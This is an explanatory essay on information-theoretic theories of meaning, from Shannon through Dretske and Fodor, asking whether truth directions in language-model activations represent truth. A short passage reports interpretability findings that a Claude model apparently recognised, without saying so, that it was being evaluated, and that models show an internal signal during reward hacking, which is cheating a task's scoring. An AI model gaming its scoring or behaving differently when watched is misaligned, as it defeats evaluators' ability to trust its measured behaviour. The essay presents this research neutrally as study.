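# Information-Theoretic Accounts of Meaning and What AI Systems Represent

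## Information, meaning and the internal states of a network

Information-theoretic accounts of meaning try to explain what a sentence, signal or state of mind is about in terms of the information it carries. They began in the early 1950s, shortly after the engineer Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of communication, and philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Luciano Floridi developed them over the following decades. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial neural networks. A network computes many intermediate values while processing an input, and some of these correlate closely with things outside the network, so they seem to represent those things.

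In a well-known study of language models, the networks behind chatbots, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", about half of them false (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023). They recorded the models' activations, the numbers inside the network, at the end of each statement. True statements separated from false ones along a straight line, and a direction found with statements on one topic often separated true from false statements on another. They concluded that large enough models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". Applied to a single state, the claim is that this direction in the model's activations represents that the sentence is true.

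The separation itself is in little doubt. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a growing body of work has found it, but adds that truth takes up more than one direction. The word "represents" is harder to justify, because the claim has two parts.

Saying that a network's internal state represents something means more than saying that the two vary together. A person's heart rate varies with excitement, and green leaves vary with past sunlight. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) cite both cases to show how little "representation" means if correlation is enough. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for a measured condition inside a system, whether or not that condition is a representation.

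The other part is that the state represents this property in particular. Even if the direction stands for something, it might stand for a property that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark raise one such rival, which they call "close association". Beijing and China often appear together in text, so "The city of Beijing is in China" is true and also pairs two closely associated names. Adding "not" separates the two properties, because the sentence becomes false while the names remain closely associated.

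Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran this kind of test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, a direction that separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly also separated negated statements almost perfectly, but it put the true ones on the false side. In the middle layers, the same procedure gave a direction that worked for both. The early direction therefore tracked something other than truth, which a test on plain statements alone could not have revealed.

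Other rival explanations have fared worse. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how far the wording of the statements could explain the results. A classifier that used only short runs of words, trained on comparisons of numbers and then tested on Spanish–English translations, scored 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The directions that Marks and Tegmark published scored 0.97 on the same transfer. Wording therefore doesn't explain the results, at least for that pair of topics. Tests like these are useful for eliminating rivals one at a time, but they don't explain what would make "truth" the right answer, which is what the philosophical theories try to do.

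### Activations, and why people read them

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in each list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens and partly by transforming each list separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total, known as the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers.

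A direction is a fixed list of 4,096 weights. A sentence's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. Marks and Tegmark's simplest method finds a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. More often, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the input from the activations. In both cases, the researcher supplies the label "true".

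People increasingly judge models by readings of their internal states. *Social Priors* (2026), for instance, fits one truth direction on a model, freezes it, and uses it to assess which of four descriptions of the world each of 15 fine-tuned versions holds true. Developers have another reason to want these readings. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worries that a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less revealing as the model does more of its work without putting it into words. Lindsey also says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

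One of Anthropic's tools shows how important the step from information to meaning can be. A copy of the model turns an activation into a short English text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes using the tool to audit two models before release. For 26% of the problems on a standard coding benchmark, the texts indicated that Claude was aware it was being evaluated. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), describes such cases as ones where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated".

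"Believed" is a strong word here, because the training rewards a text for carrying enough information to recover the activation, and the paper notes that nothing in the training explicitly favours faithful texts. Anthropic warns that the texts can be wrong and tries to corroborate them by other methods. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a similar inference. It reports an internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task by cheating, and its title describes this as knowledge. Both conclusions may be correct, but each needs an argument that a state which occurs with a condition is also about that condition.

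### Two ways of meaning something

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or computational state, from its content, which is what that state means or is about. "Horse" and "cheval" are different vehicles with the same content. A note reading "there is a horse in the field" keeps its content when the field is empty, so it can be false. The vehicle of the truth direction is a pattern across 4,096 numbers. Researchers can measure this pattern as precisely as they like, but its content is disputed.

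A second distinction is between two senses of the verb "means". Smoke means fire, and the word "fire" also means fire, but in a different way. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called the first kind natural meaning and the second nonnatural meaning. If someone's spots mean measles, nobody can consistently add that the patient doesn't have measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can consistently add that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus isn't full, because the rings have the same meaning either way.

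Grice gave other ways to tell the two kinds of meaning apart. The meaning of the rings, unlike that of the spots, can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"). The conductor also meant something by the rings, or at least should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

Of the two, only nonnatural meaning allows misrepresentation, where a state's content is false of the case that produced it. It therefore looks like the right model for a belief, or for an activation that is supposed to represent a sentence as true and might be mistaken. But Grice explained nonnatural meaning through intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. In one example, a man shows Mr. X a photograph of an acquaintance being over-familiar with Mrs. X. Grice denies that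 the photograph has nonnatural meaning, because it would arouse suspicion even if the man had left it lying about by accident. A drawing of the same scene does have nonnatural meaning, because it has its effect only if Mr. X takes the man to be informing him of something.

No one, including the developers, produces an activation in layer 15 of a network to tell anybody anything, and most developers will never look at it. If the activation has content that can be false, that content must come from something other than a speaker's intention. The theories that follow are attempts to explain that content in terms of natural facts, starting with probabilities.

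### Shannon's measure of information

Information-theoretic accounts of meaning start from mathematics that Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to work out how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry. A source selects a message from a set of possible messages, a transmitter turns it into a signal, noise may corrupt the signal on the way, and a receiver has to reconstruct the message at the other end. Engineers build the line before anyone knows which messages people will send, so it must work for all of them. The design depends on how many possible messages there are and how probable each one is. Shannon granted that messages frequently have meaning, but held that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

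Later writers call log₂(1/p) the surprise of an event with probability p, measured in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, an event with one chance in eight has 3 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. The logarithm makes the surprises of independent events add up. This suits the way equipment scales, since a relay with two positions stores one bit and N such relays store N bits.

The entropy of a variable X is its average surprise:

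H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, its formula is the only one that meets three conditions he thought reasonable. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally likely options. Splitting one choice into two successive choices should also leave the total unchanged when each later choice is weighted by its probability of arising.

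A source's entropy does not depend on whether its output means anything. Shannon produced imitation English by picking each word according to how often it follows the one before, which gave strings such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Nobody meant anything by this text, but the procedure that generated it has an entropy like any other source. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) separates three levels of problem: how accurately symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively they influence conduct. The mathematics applies most directly to accuracy.

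Mutual information connects two variables. Let H(X|Y) be the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Sudan and Kim (2006), in lecture notes on the subject, write the same quantity as a sum over pairs of outcomes, which makes its symmetry plain: Y tells an observer exactly as much about X as X does about Y. That is already a reason not to identify it with meaning. Fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and a sentence about Paris is not matched by a Paris about the sentence.

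Some signals in Shannon's examples stand for things. In telegraphy, a dot stands for the letter E because people created a code and used it to send and receive messages. The statistics of English explain only why it saves time to give the most common letter the shortest symbol. Nobody created a code for the activations of a language model. Training produced them, and researchers interpret them afterwards using correlations, without a codebook.

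One theorem about mutual information matters for everything later. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, so that for anyone who already knows Y, learning X is no further help in predicting Z. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(X;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z) and I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Z carries no more information about X than about Y, and no more about X than Y does. Xie summarizes this in lecture notes for a Duke University course: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". Once a language model's weights are fixed, the present state of the world can affect its activations only through the input text. The activations therefore carry at least as much information about the text as about the world the text describes.

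The theorem limits the amount of information but not its format. Baker and colleagues point out that the retina's output already contains the identity of the objects in view, but in a form that simple decoders cannot use. Later stages of the visual system make information about the objects easier to extract without adding any.

### A horse, a cow at dusk and a detector

In a simple example, a field contains a horse with probability 0.4, a cow at dusk with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.5. A detector has an internal state R that turns on with probability 0.9 if there is a horse, with probability 0.4 if there is a cow at dusk, and never if there is neither.

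| In the field | Probability | Chance that R comes on | Probability of this case with R on | Probability given R on | Probability given R off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Cow at dusk | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and its entries add up to P(R) = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. Dividing each entry by that total gives P(horse given R) = 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 and P(cow given R) = 0.04/0.4 = 0.1.

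The mutual information between R and the field is the uncertainty about whether R is on, minus the average uncertainty that remains after an observer sees the field. R's two states have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so the initial uncertainty is 0.971 bits. An observer who sees the field has 0.469 bits of uncertainty left if it contains a horse, 0.971 bits if it contains a cow at dusk, and none if it is empty. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.4 × 0.469 + 0.1 × 0.971 = 0.285 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.971 − 0.285 = 0.686, or about 0.69 bits.

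The table fits more than one reading of R. If R means "horse", the natural reading, the detector is right nine times out of ten when R comes on, and wrong the tenth time because a cow has triggered it. If R means "horse or cow at dusk", the detector never comes on in error, because R stays off in an empty field. Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem.

Mutual information does not solve this problem. R carries 0.57 bits about whether there is a horse in the field and 0.61 bits about whether there is either animal, so a rule that picked the distinction about which R carries more information would choose the disjunction. Other facts in the table favour the horse. R's coming on raises the probability of a horse from 0.4 to 0.9 but leaves the probability of a cow at dusk at 0.1. A theory of meaning has to specify which of these facts bears on meaning, and why.

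The mutual information would also stay at 0.69 bits if the detector's on and off states were swapped in every case. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who has just put on prism glasses that flip the visual image. This person reaches left for things on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are, yet its states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

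The chain can be extended with a lamp that lights four times in five when the detector R is on and never otherwise. The lamp carries 0.47 bits about the field and 0.62 bits about R. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot carry more information about the field than about R. If a state were about whatever it carries the most information about, the lamp would be about the detector and not about anything in the field.

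All of this assumes that R represents something. The table would be the same whether R opened a gate for horses or was a patch of paint that happened to change colour and had no effect on anything. The truth direction raises the same difficulties. A true sentence takes the place of the horse, and a false sentence whose words often appear together takes the place of the cow at dusk.

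## 1952–1953: Content measured by what a sentence rules out

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel set out to measure meaning, which Shannon had put aside. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), they complained that people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from a theory that officially had nothing to do with it. They proposed a separate theory for declarative sentences, and followed the report with a journal article, *Semantic Information* (1953). They started from the idea that a sentence is informative because it rules out possibilities. "It will rain tomorrow morning" is more informative than "It will rain tomorrow" because it rules out more ways the day could go.

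Carnap and Bar-Hillel called the quantity they measured "semantic information". Unlike Floridi, who later required semantic information to be true, they allowed it to be false. They also set aside what a speaker intends and what a particular listener learns. Their measure is meant for an "ideal" receiver, who knows all of logic and mathematics and instantly draws every consequence of what he is told. They compared this receiver to the ideal gas in physics, which is a useful concept although no actual gas is ideal.

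### A world with 64 states

Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. The census records only whether each person is male and whether they are young, treating "female" as "not male" and "old" as "not young". A state-description is a sentence that specifies both attributes for all three people. This involves six yes-or-no choices, so there are 2⁶ = 64 state-descriptions, one for each possible state of the community. Floridi (2004), in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, reuses this structure with three plane figures, each of which is four-sided or not and right-angled or not.

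The count of 64 assumes that the predicates are logically independent. If the predicates were "married" and "bachelor" instead of "male" and "young", some combinations would be impossible.

The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves open whether c is male or female and whether c is young or old, so it holds in 4 states and rules out the other 60. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined the content of a sentence as the set of states it rules out. This definition meets a requirement they had already set, that the information in one sentence includes the information in another exactly when the first logically implies the second.

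Turning the set into a number requires a weight for each state. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the logical probability of a sentence, p(s), is the total weight of the states in which it holds. This is a probability in advance of any evidence, which depends on the structure of the language and not on how often anything happens. The simplest choice gives every state the same weight, 1/64. The two measures are then

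cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

| Sentence | States left open | p | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete description of a, b and c | 1 | 1/64 | 63/64 | 6 |
| a is male and young, and b is female and young | 4 | 1/16 | 15/16 | 4 |
| a is male | 32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| At least one of the three is male | 56 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.19 |
| a is male or a is not male | 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

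The theory has two measures because people have conflicting intuitions about how information adds up. Take "a is male" and "a is young", neither of which makes the other more likely. By inf, they carry 1 bit each and 2 bits together. By cont, they score 1/2 each but only 3/4 together, because both rule out the states in which a is an old woman, and cont counts those states once. By cont, a listener who hears a series of such facts gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, which seems wrong if the facts have nothing to do with each other.

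For other pairs of sentences, cont is additive and inf is not. "a is male" and "a is female or b is male" exclude no state in common, so their cont values, 1/2 and 1/4, add up to the pair's 3/4. Their inf values, 1 and 0.42 bits, add up to only 1.42, while the pair carries 2 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that "amount of information" covers at least two concepts, and kept both measures.

### "Too informative to be true"

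Suppose messages arrive one at a time, and each rules out a different one of the census world's 64 states. Every message adds 1/64 to cont. The first adds only about 0.02 bits to inf, since 63 states remain, while the sixty-third adds a full bit by reducing two states to one, which gives the listener a complete description. A sixty-fourth message would rule out the last state and make the messages jointly contradictory. Their joint probability would be 0, so cont would reach its maximum of 1 and inf would become infinite.

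A contradiction logically implies every sentence, so by the requirement about implication its information includes that of every sentence. Any measure that never assigns a sentence a lower value than it assigns to something the sentence implies will therefore assign contradictions the maximum value, whatever its formula.

Floridi named this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. In his example, "A triangle has four sides" has more content than the true statement that the earth has only one moon. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had already seen the problem. They wrote that a self-contradictory sentence "asserts too much; it is too informative to be ...". They explained that semantic information, as they meant it, does not imply truth, and that a false sentence can have a lot of content.

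The reply is consistent if cont measures only how much a sentence excludes, but it is less convincing if cont is meant to measure what someone could learn. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had introduced semantic information as the information a sentence would carry for an ideal receiver, and they admitted that no ideal receiver would accept a contradiction. D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, objects that a contradiction does not narrow down how things might be. It rules out every possibility, including the one that a complete description would leave.

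Floridi points out that Shannon's theory avoids the problem because it divides all the probability in advance among outcomes that can actually occur. Later writers on semantic information have given contradictions an infinite value, given them zero, or excluded them. Floridi's solution measures how far a sentence is from the actual situation, but Coghill (2025) argues in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* that this does not remove the paradox.

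Logical and mathematical truths pose a similar difficulty at the other end of the scale. They rule nothing out, so "17 × 19 = 323" carries zero information, even for someone who has just worked it out with effort. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this but allowed that such a sentence might carry plenty of psychological information for a particular person. Philosophers call the general problem the scandal of deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes the logician Jaakko Hintikka's attempt to solve it as heroic but ultimately unsuccessful. Hintikka did extend the theory to a much richer logical language.

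### What someone has to supply first

The theory has one clear advantage over mutual information as an account of meaning. "There is a horse in the field" rules out the same states whether or not a horse is there, so it can have content and be false. Grice's nonnatural meaning also allows for falsehood, but the way smoke means fire does not. However, Carnap and Bar-Hillel start with a language whose sentences already mean something. They stipulate that "M" stands for being male, and every number in the table would be the same if it stood for being left-handed.

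The horse detector shows that the theory can measure the content of each possible reading of a signal but offers no way to choose between them. Suppose the field has three equally weighted states: a horse, a cow at dusk, or neither. If the detector's state R means "horse", it rules out two of the three, with a cont of 2/3 and an inf of 1.58 bits. If R means "horse or cow at dusk", it rules out only the third, with a cont of 1/3 and an inf of 0.58 bits. Preferring the reading with more content wouldn't help, because the best reading of R would then be a contradiction, which rules out every state.

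Carnap and Bar-Hillel were willing to treat a thermometer's readings as a noisy version of the temperature, but only "for somebody who is interested in the temperatures". They developed a counterpart to mutual information, using logical probabilities, and applied it to an intelligence test taken by a man called Jones. Measuring his intelligence directly, if that were possible, would be expected to yield 1.5 bits, but the test is expected to yield only 0.25 bits about his intelligence, so they called it "a pretty poor one". The measure is symmetric, like mutual information, so only the tester's interest makes the score evidence about intelligence rather than the reverse.

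The values also depend on which predicates the language treats as basic. In the census language, "a is a young male" has a probability of 1/4 and carries 2 bits. In a language with a basic predicate "boy", defined to cover exactly the same people, "a is a boy" has a probability of 1/2 and carries 1 bit. The values differ because every basic predicate is assigned the same probability as its negation.

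Carnap and Bar-Hillel treated the choice of predicates as a question of efficiency. A New Yorker might usefully call temperatures below 40°F cold, those above 75°F warm, and those in between temperate. In San Francisco, almost every report in this vocabulary would be "temperate", so they suggested moving the boundaries to 50°F and 60°F. When researchers describe an activation in a network, however, the choice of vocabulary is part of what they dispute, since they could label it "true" or "made of words that often appear together".

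The weights must be chosen as well as the predicates. With equal weights, oddly, the ideal receiver cannot generalize from experience. After learning that a and b are male, it still gives "c is male" a probability of 1/2. Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore also used a second assignment, m\*, which divides the probability equally among the 20 possible headcounts, such as "two young men and one old woman", and then equally among the states that fit each headcount. Under m\*, learning that a and b are male raises the probability that c is male to 2/3, so "c is male" then carries 0.58 bits instead of 1. A complete description, which always carries 6 bits under equal weights, carries about 4.3 bits under m\* if all three people are of the same kind, 5.9 if only two are, and 6.9 if all three differ.

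Engineers still use the approach. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (2026) builds a communication system on logical probabilities. It describes them as objective because any rational agent who knows the language's logical structure and the chosen inductive method can reproduce them. That is a reasonable sense of "objective", but it applies only after someone has chosen the language and the method.

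Neither measure depends on whether a sentence is true. D'Alfonso describes a world in which the weather may be hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. If it is hot, rainy and windy, a forecast that gets all three right and one that gets all three wrong both have a cont of 0.875 and an inf of 3 bits. D'Alfonso takes this as a reason to measure information partly by closeness to the truth. For a theory of what a state represents, though, independence from truth is an advantage, because a state must have content to be mistaken.

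### Why a token's surprisal is something else

The formula for inf is easy to confuse with the formula for surprisal, a quantity that language models routinely produce. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a language model associates sequences of tokens with probabilities. A token's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives it after the preceding text, and the surprisal of a string is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Inf is additive in the same way, since the inf of a pair of sentences is the inf of the first plus the information in the second, given the first.

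Carnap and Bar-Hillel noted that the formula for inf resembles Shannon's but uses a different kind of probability. Communication theory measures the statistical rarity of a message, using probabilities over strings, while inf uses the logical probability of what the message asserts, which is defined over possible states of the world.

A sentence's inf can be very different from its surprisal. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) notes that a tautology has a logical probability of one but a statistical probability close to zero. People rarely write "a is male or a is not male", so the sentence can have a high surprisal while its inf is 0. "A triangle has four sides" has an infinite inf but, as an ordinary string of words, a finite surprisal. In the census, "b is old" and "b is not young" both carry 1 bit, but a model may give one wording a much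 higher probability than the other. A spelling mistake can add several bits of surprisal without changing what the sentence rules out.

Surprisal also increases with length. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that printed English carries about 1 bit per letter, out of a possible 4.8, and that token probabilities from language models have confirmed Shannon's early estimate. At that rate, a 90-letter sentence describing everyone in the census would have a surprisal of about 90 bits, while its inf, with equal weights, would be 6.

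Surprisal has some relation to the world, since models learn from text that people write about it. A model trained on a lot of text about Paris will probably assign high surprisal to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." But surprisal also reflects wording, topic and writers' habits, and a sentence's total surprisal doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

In their 1952 report, Carnap and Bar-Hillel suggested that anyone who wants to talk about the information in letters or sound waves can talk instead about the sentence "The sequence of letters … has been transmitted". Surprisal is closer to a measure of that sentence, which reports that the words appeared, but it uses the model's learned probabilities in place of logical ones.

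Probabilities over strings can be converted into probabilities over states of the world, but not by arithmetic alone, because someone has to decide which strings mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the next-token probability as one factor in the probability of a complete response, and distinguishes both from probabilities over "semantic states". To get probabilities over semantic states, it groups possible responses into categories defined for the application.

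## 1981–1990: Dretske's theory of natural information and the problem of error

Unlike Carnap and Bar-Hillel, who began with a language whose sentences already had meanings, the philosopher Fred Dretske began with signals such as fuel gauges, animal tracks and starlight, which indicate the state of something else whether or not anyone reads them. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he tried to define the information in such signals and then explain belief in terms of it. He wrote in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) that information existed before people did and was the "raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

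Dretske took from Shannon the idea that information depends on the probability of conditions at a source, given a signal. But he defined the information that a single signal carries instead of using Shannon's averages, because only amounts of information can be averaged, not content. For example, there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

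### Why information has to be certain

On Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is some object or situation, F is a property it may have, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given the reading, the probability that there is some petrol is 1. Background knowledge affects what the receiver learns. For example, a chess player who learns that a knight isn't on one square also learns that it is on another, if the player already knows that it must be on one of the two.

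Knowledge is a state with content, so a theory meant to explain content can't keep knowledge in the definition. Dretske's later version uses background conditions instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains.

The link between signal and source also has to be lawful. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, because it wouldn't read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F, but it carries none about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm. Information also cannot be false, because if the probability that s is F is 1, then s is F. Dretske compared false information to decoy ducks, which are not a kind of duck.

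Dretske had several reasons for requiring a conditional probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91), but not that s is both, since the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Any threshold below 1 would also be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red. Raising the probability doesn't help, because someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery doesn't know that it will lose.

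Another reason to require a probability of 1, and a more important one for a theory of meaning, is that it lets information pass along a chain. Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He called this the xerox principle. A brain learns about a distant object through many intermediate stages, and without the principle the information could fail to arrive even though no stage had lost it. A threshold of 0.9 would allow this. If each stage is right with probability 0.91, independently of the others, and one error ruins the message, the message arrives intact with probability 0.83 after two stages and 0.47 after eight.

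The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that information does behave this way. In *Probability and information*, a reply published alongside the précis, he wrote that copying introduces errors and that people expect information to decay and plan for it. The data-processing inequality supports his view, because it limits how much information can survive a chain and doesn't guarantee that any will. Suppes also noted that particle counters in serious experiments always give some false alarms. They would fail Dretske's test, yet it would be absurd to say that the experiments conveyed no information.

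Dretske argued in defence that anyone who calculates such probabilities holds some things fixed. A voltmeter's spring could weaken or a prankster could interfere, but engineers ignore these possibilities when they call the meter a noiseless channel. Dretske called the fixed circumstances channel conditions and gave departures from them a probability of 0. People similarly call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. Dretske admitted that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic.

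This is a large admission, because in the example of the field, someone could make the absence of cows a channel condition, which would raise the probability of a horse given R from 0.9 to 1. Dretske would presumably have objected. He wrote that if the boy at the door could be Jimmy's twin, seeing him doesn't carry the information that it is Jimmy, however rarely the twin comes home at that hour. But it takes judgement to decide that the possibility of a twin counts and the possibility of a weak spring doesn't. Artiga and Sebastián say in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that, even with the background conditions granted, it is extremely hard to find two states in nature where one makes the other certain. Many later theories compare probabilities below 1 instead.

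### From information to content

A signal that carries one piece of information usually carries others nested within it. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and, by the xerox principle, that someone is pressing the button. Beliefs are more selective, because a person can believe that a glass contains water without believing anything about oxygen atoms.

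To pick out one content from the many pieces of information a state carries, Dretske distinguished between two ways of carrying information. A state carries a piece of information in digital form if it is the most specific information the state carries about its source, and in analog form if it is nested in something more specific. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple in analog form, because it also shows the apple's colour, its size and the orange beside it. The statement "That is an apple" carries the same information in digital form, without those details.

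Dretske thought that seeing is like the photograph and believing is like the statement. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see 28 people without believing that there are 28. To recognize something, a system has to discard information. A program that reads handwriting, for example, must ignore the size and slant of each letter A so that every A produces the same internal state. The content of a state is then the information it carries in digital form. The philosopher Robert Cummins, who examines the theory in *Covariance II* and the chapters after it, describes this content as the one piece of information nested in no other.

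### The disjunction problem

By this standard, the content of the horse detector's state R is "horse or cow at dusk". When R turns on, the probability of a horse or a cow at dusk rises from 0.5 to 1, so R carries that information. Nothing more specific about the field has a probability of 1. The probability of a horse is only 0.9, so R does not mean "horse".

The theory gives some sensible results here. Unlike mutual information, the relation of carrying information isn't symmetric, since an animal in the field doesn't make it certain that R is on. The lamp, which lights only when R is on, carries the same information about the field as R does, as the xerox principle requires. When R is off, it carries no information about what is in the field. The probability of an empty field rises from 0.5 to 0.83, but a horse or a cow could still be there.

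But with this content, R can never be wrong. Changing the numbers wouldn't help, as long as cows sometimes turn R on. The most specific thing that is certain when a state is on includes everything that can turn it on, so nothing outside the content can cause an error.

Jerry Fodor argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that this difficulty affects causal theories of representation in general. He pointed out that a picture can show a unicorn, but something merely possible can't cause anything. If a state's truth condition is whatever caused the state, then that condition holds every time the state occurs, so the state can never be false. This is the best-known form of the disjunction problem. Cummins illustrates it with a cat called Graycat, which triggers somebody's "dog" state. Any reason a causal theorist has to say that the state misrepresents Graycat is a better reason to say that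 it meant "dog or cat" all along.

Fodor still thought a causal theory was the best hope for a psychology that takes beliefs seriously. But the theory would have to distinguish the causes that fix a state's content from its other causes without relying on what the state means.

### Good light and good teaching

One remedy is to count only what turns R on in good conditions. No cow turns R on by day, so R's response to a cow at dusk would be an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out Fodor's objections. R might mean "horse in daylight". Or it might mean "horse" by day and "horse or cow" at dusk, since what R correlates with in one set of conditions doesn't settle what it means in another.

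Dretske's own solution appealed to learning. Adults teach a child the concept of a bird by showing her birds and other things and correcting her, until an internal state responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Dretske supposed that teachers take care to provide signals good enough to carry that information. After learning, the state has the function of carrying this information, and later instances of it can fail to do so. If the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief. Similarly, blue ink on a map means water even where the mapmaker has put it by mistake.

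Dretske also used learning to distinguish contents that always occur together. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every signal that carries information about water also carries information about oxygen. But a child who has learned "water" doesn't apply the word to rust or air, which shows that she hasn't become sensitive to oxygen as such.

Fodor replied that the same errors could have happened during training. Suppose that R's training lasts a month, and that during this time the field contains either horses or nothing, so there is a horse every time R comes on. On the evening after training ends, a cow turns R on, and Dretske would count this as R's first error. But a cow in the field a day earlier would have been just as likely to turn R on. Dretske required a lawful link between a signal and what it carries information about. R came on only for horses that month because no cows happened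 to come, so it never carried the information that there was a horse. It had learned to detect a horse or a cow at dusk. The teacher may have wanted R to detect only horses, but Dretske set out to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions.

Fodor also doubted that learning has a clear end. Cummins adds that creatures apparently learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, and that a theory based on learning leaves out innate representations. A neural network's training does have a clear end when developers freeze its weights, but that doesn't answer the objection that the cow could have come a day earlier.

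### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, was to ask which causal connections depend on which. Cows at dusk turn R on only because they look like horses. If horses didn't turn R on, cows wouldn't either. But if the detector learned to tell the two apart, horses would still turn R on and cows wouldn't. The cow connection depends on the horse connection but not the other way round, so R means "horse".

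More exactly, R means "horse" if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that horses cause R.
- Anything else that causes R does so only because horses do, while horses' causing R doesn't depend on those other causes.
- The dependence holds at a single time and isn't just a matter of history.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food. Because the theory is about laws, it can also cover creatures that don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of bunyips, which have never caused thoughts about bunyips but would if they existed.

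Cummins, whose own example uses mice and shrews, objects that the asymmetry depends on how the connections are broken. If horses stopped looking the way they do, they would no longer turn R on, but cows at dusk still would. If R stopped responding to that look, neither animal would turn it on, and the dependence would be mutual. Fodor gets the asymmetry only by breaking the horse connection through a change in the detector and the cow connection through a change in cows. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against this, but he finds it hard to believe that R means "horse" because of such a contrived condition.

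The example also raises the distality problem. Horses affect R only through the way they look, so the connection between horses and R depends on the connection between that look and R. The reverse isn't true, since R would still respond to the look even if horses lost it. By Fodor's test, R would mean "horse-like look", and responding to a cow with that look would not be an error.

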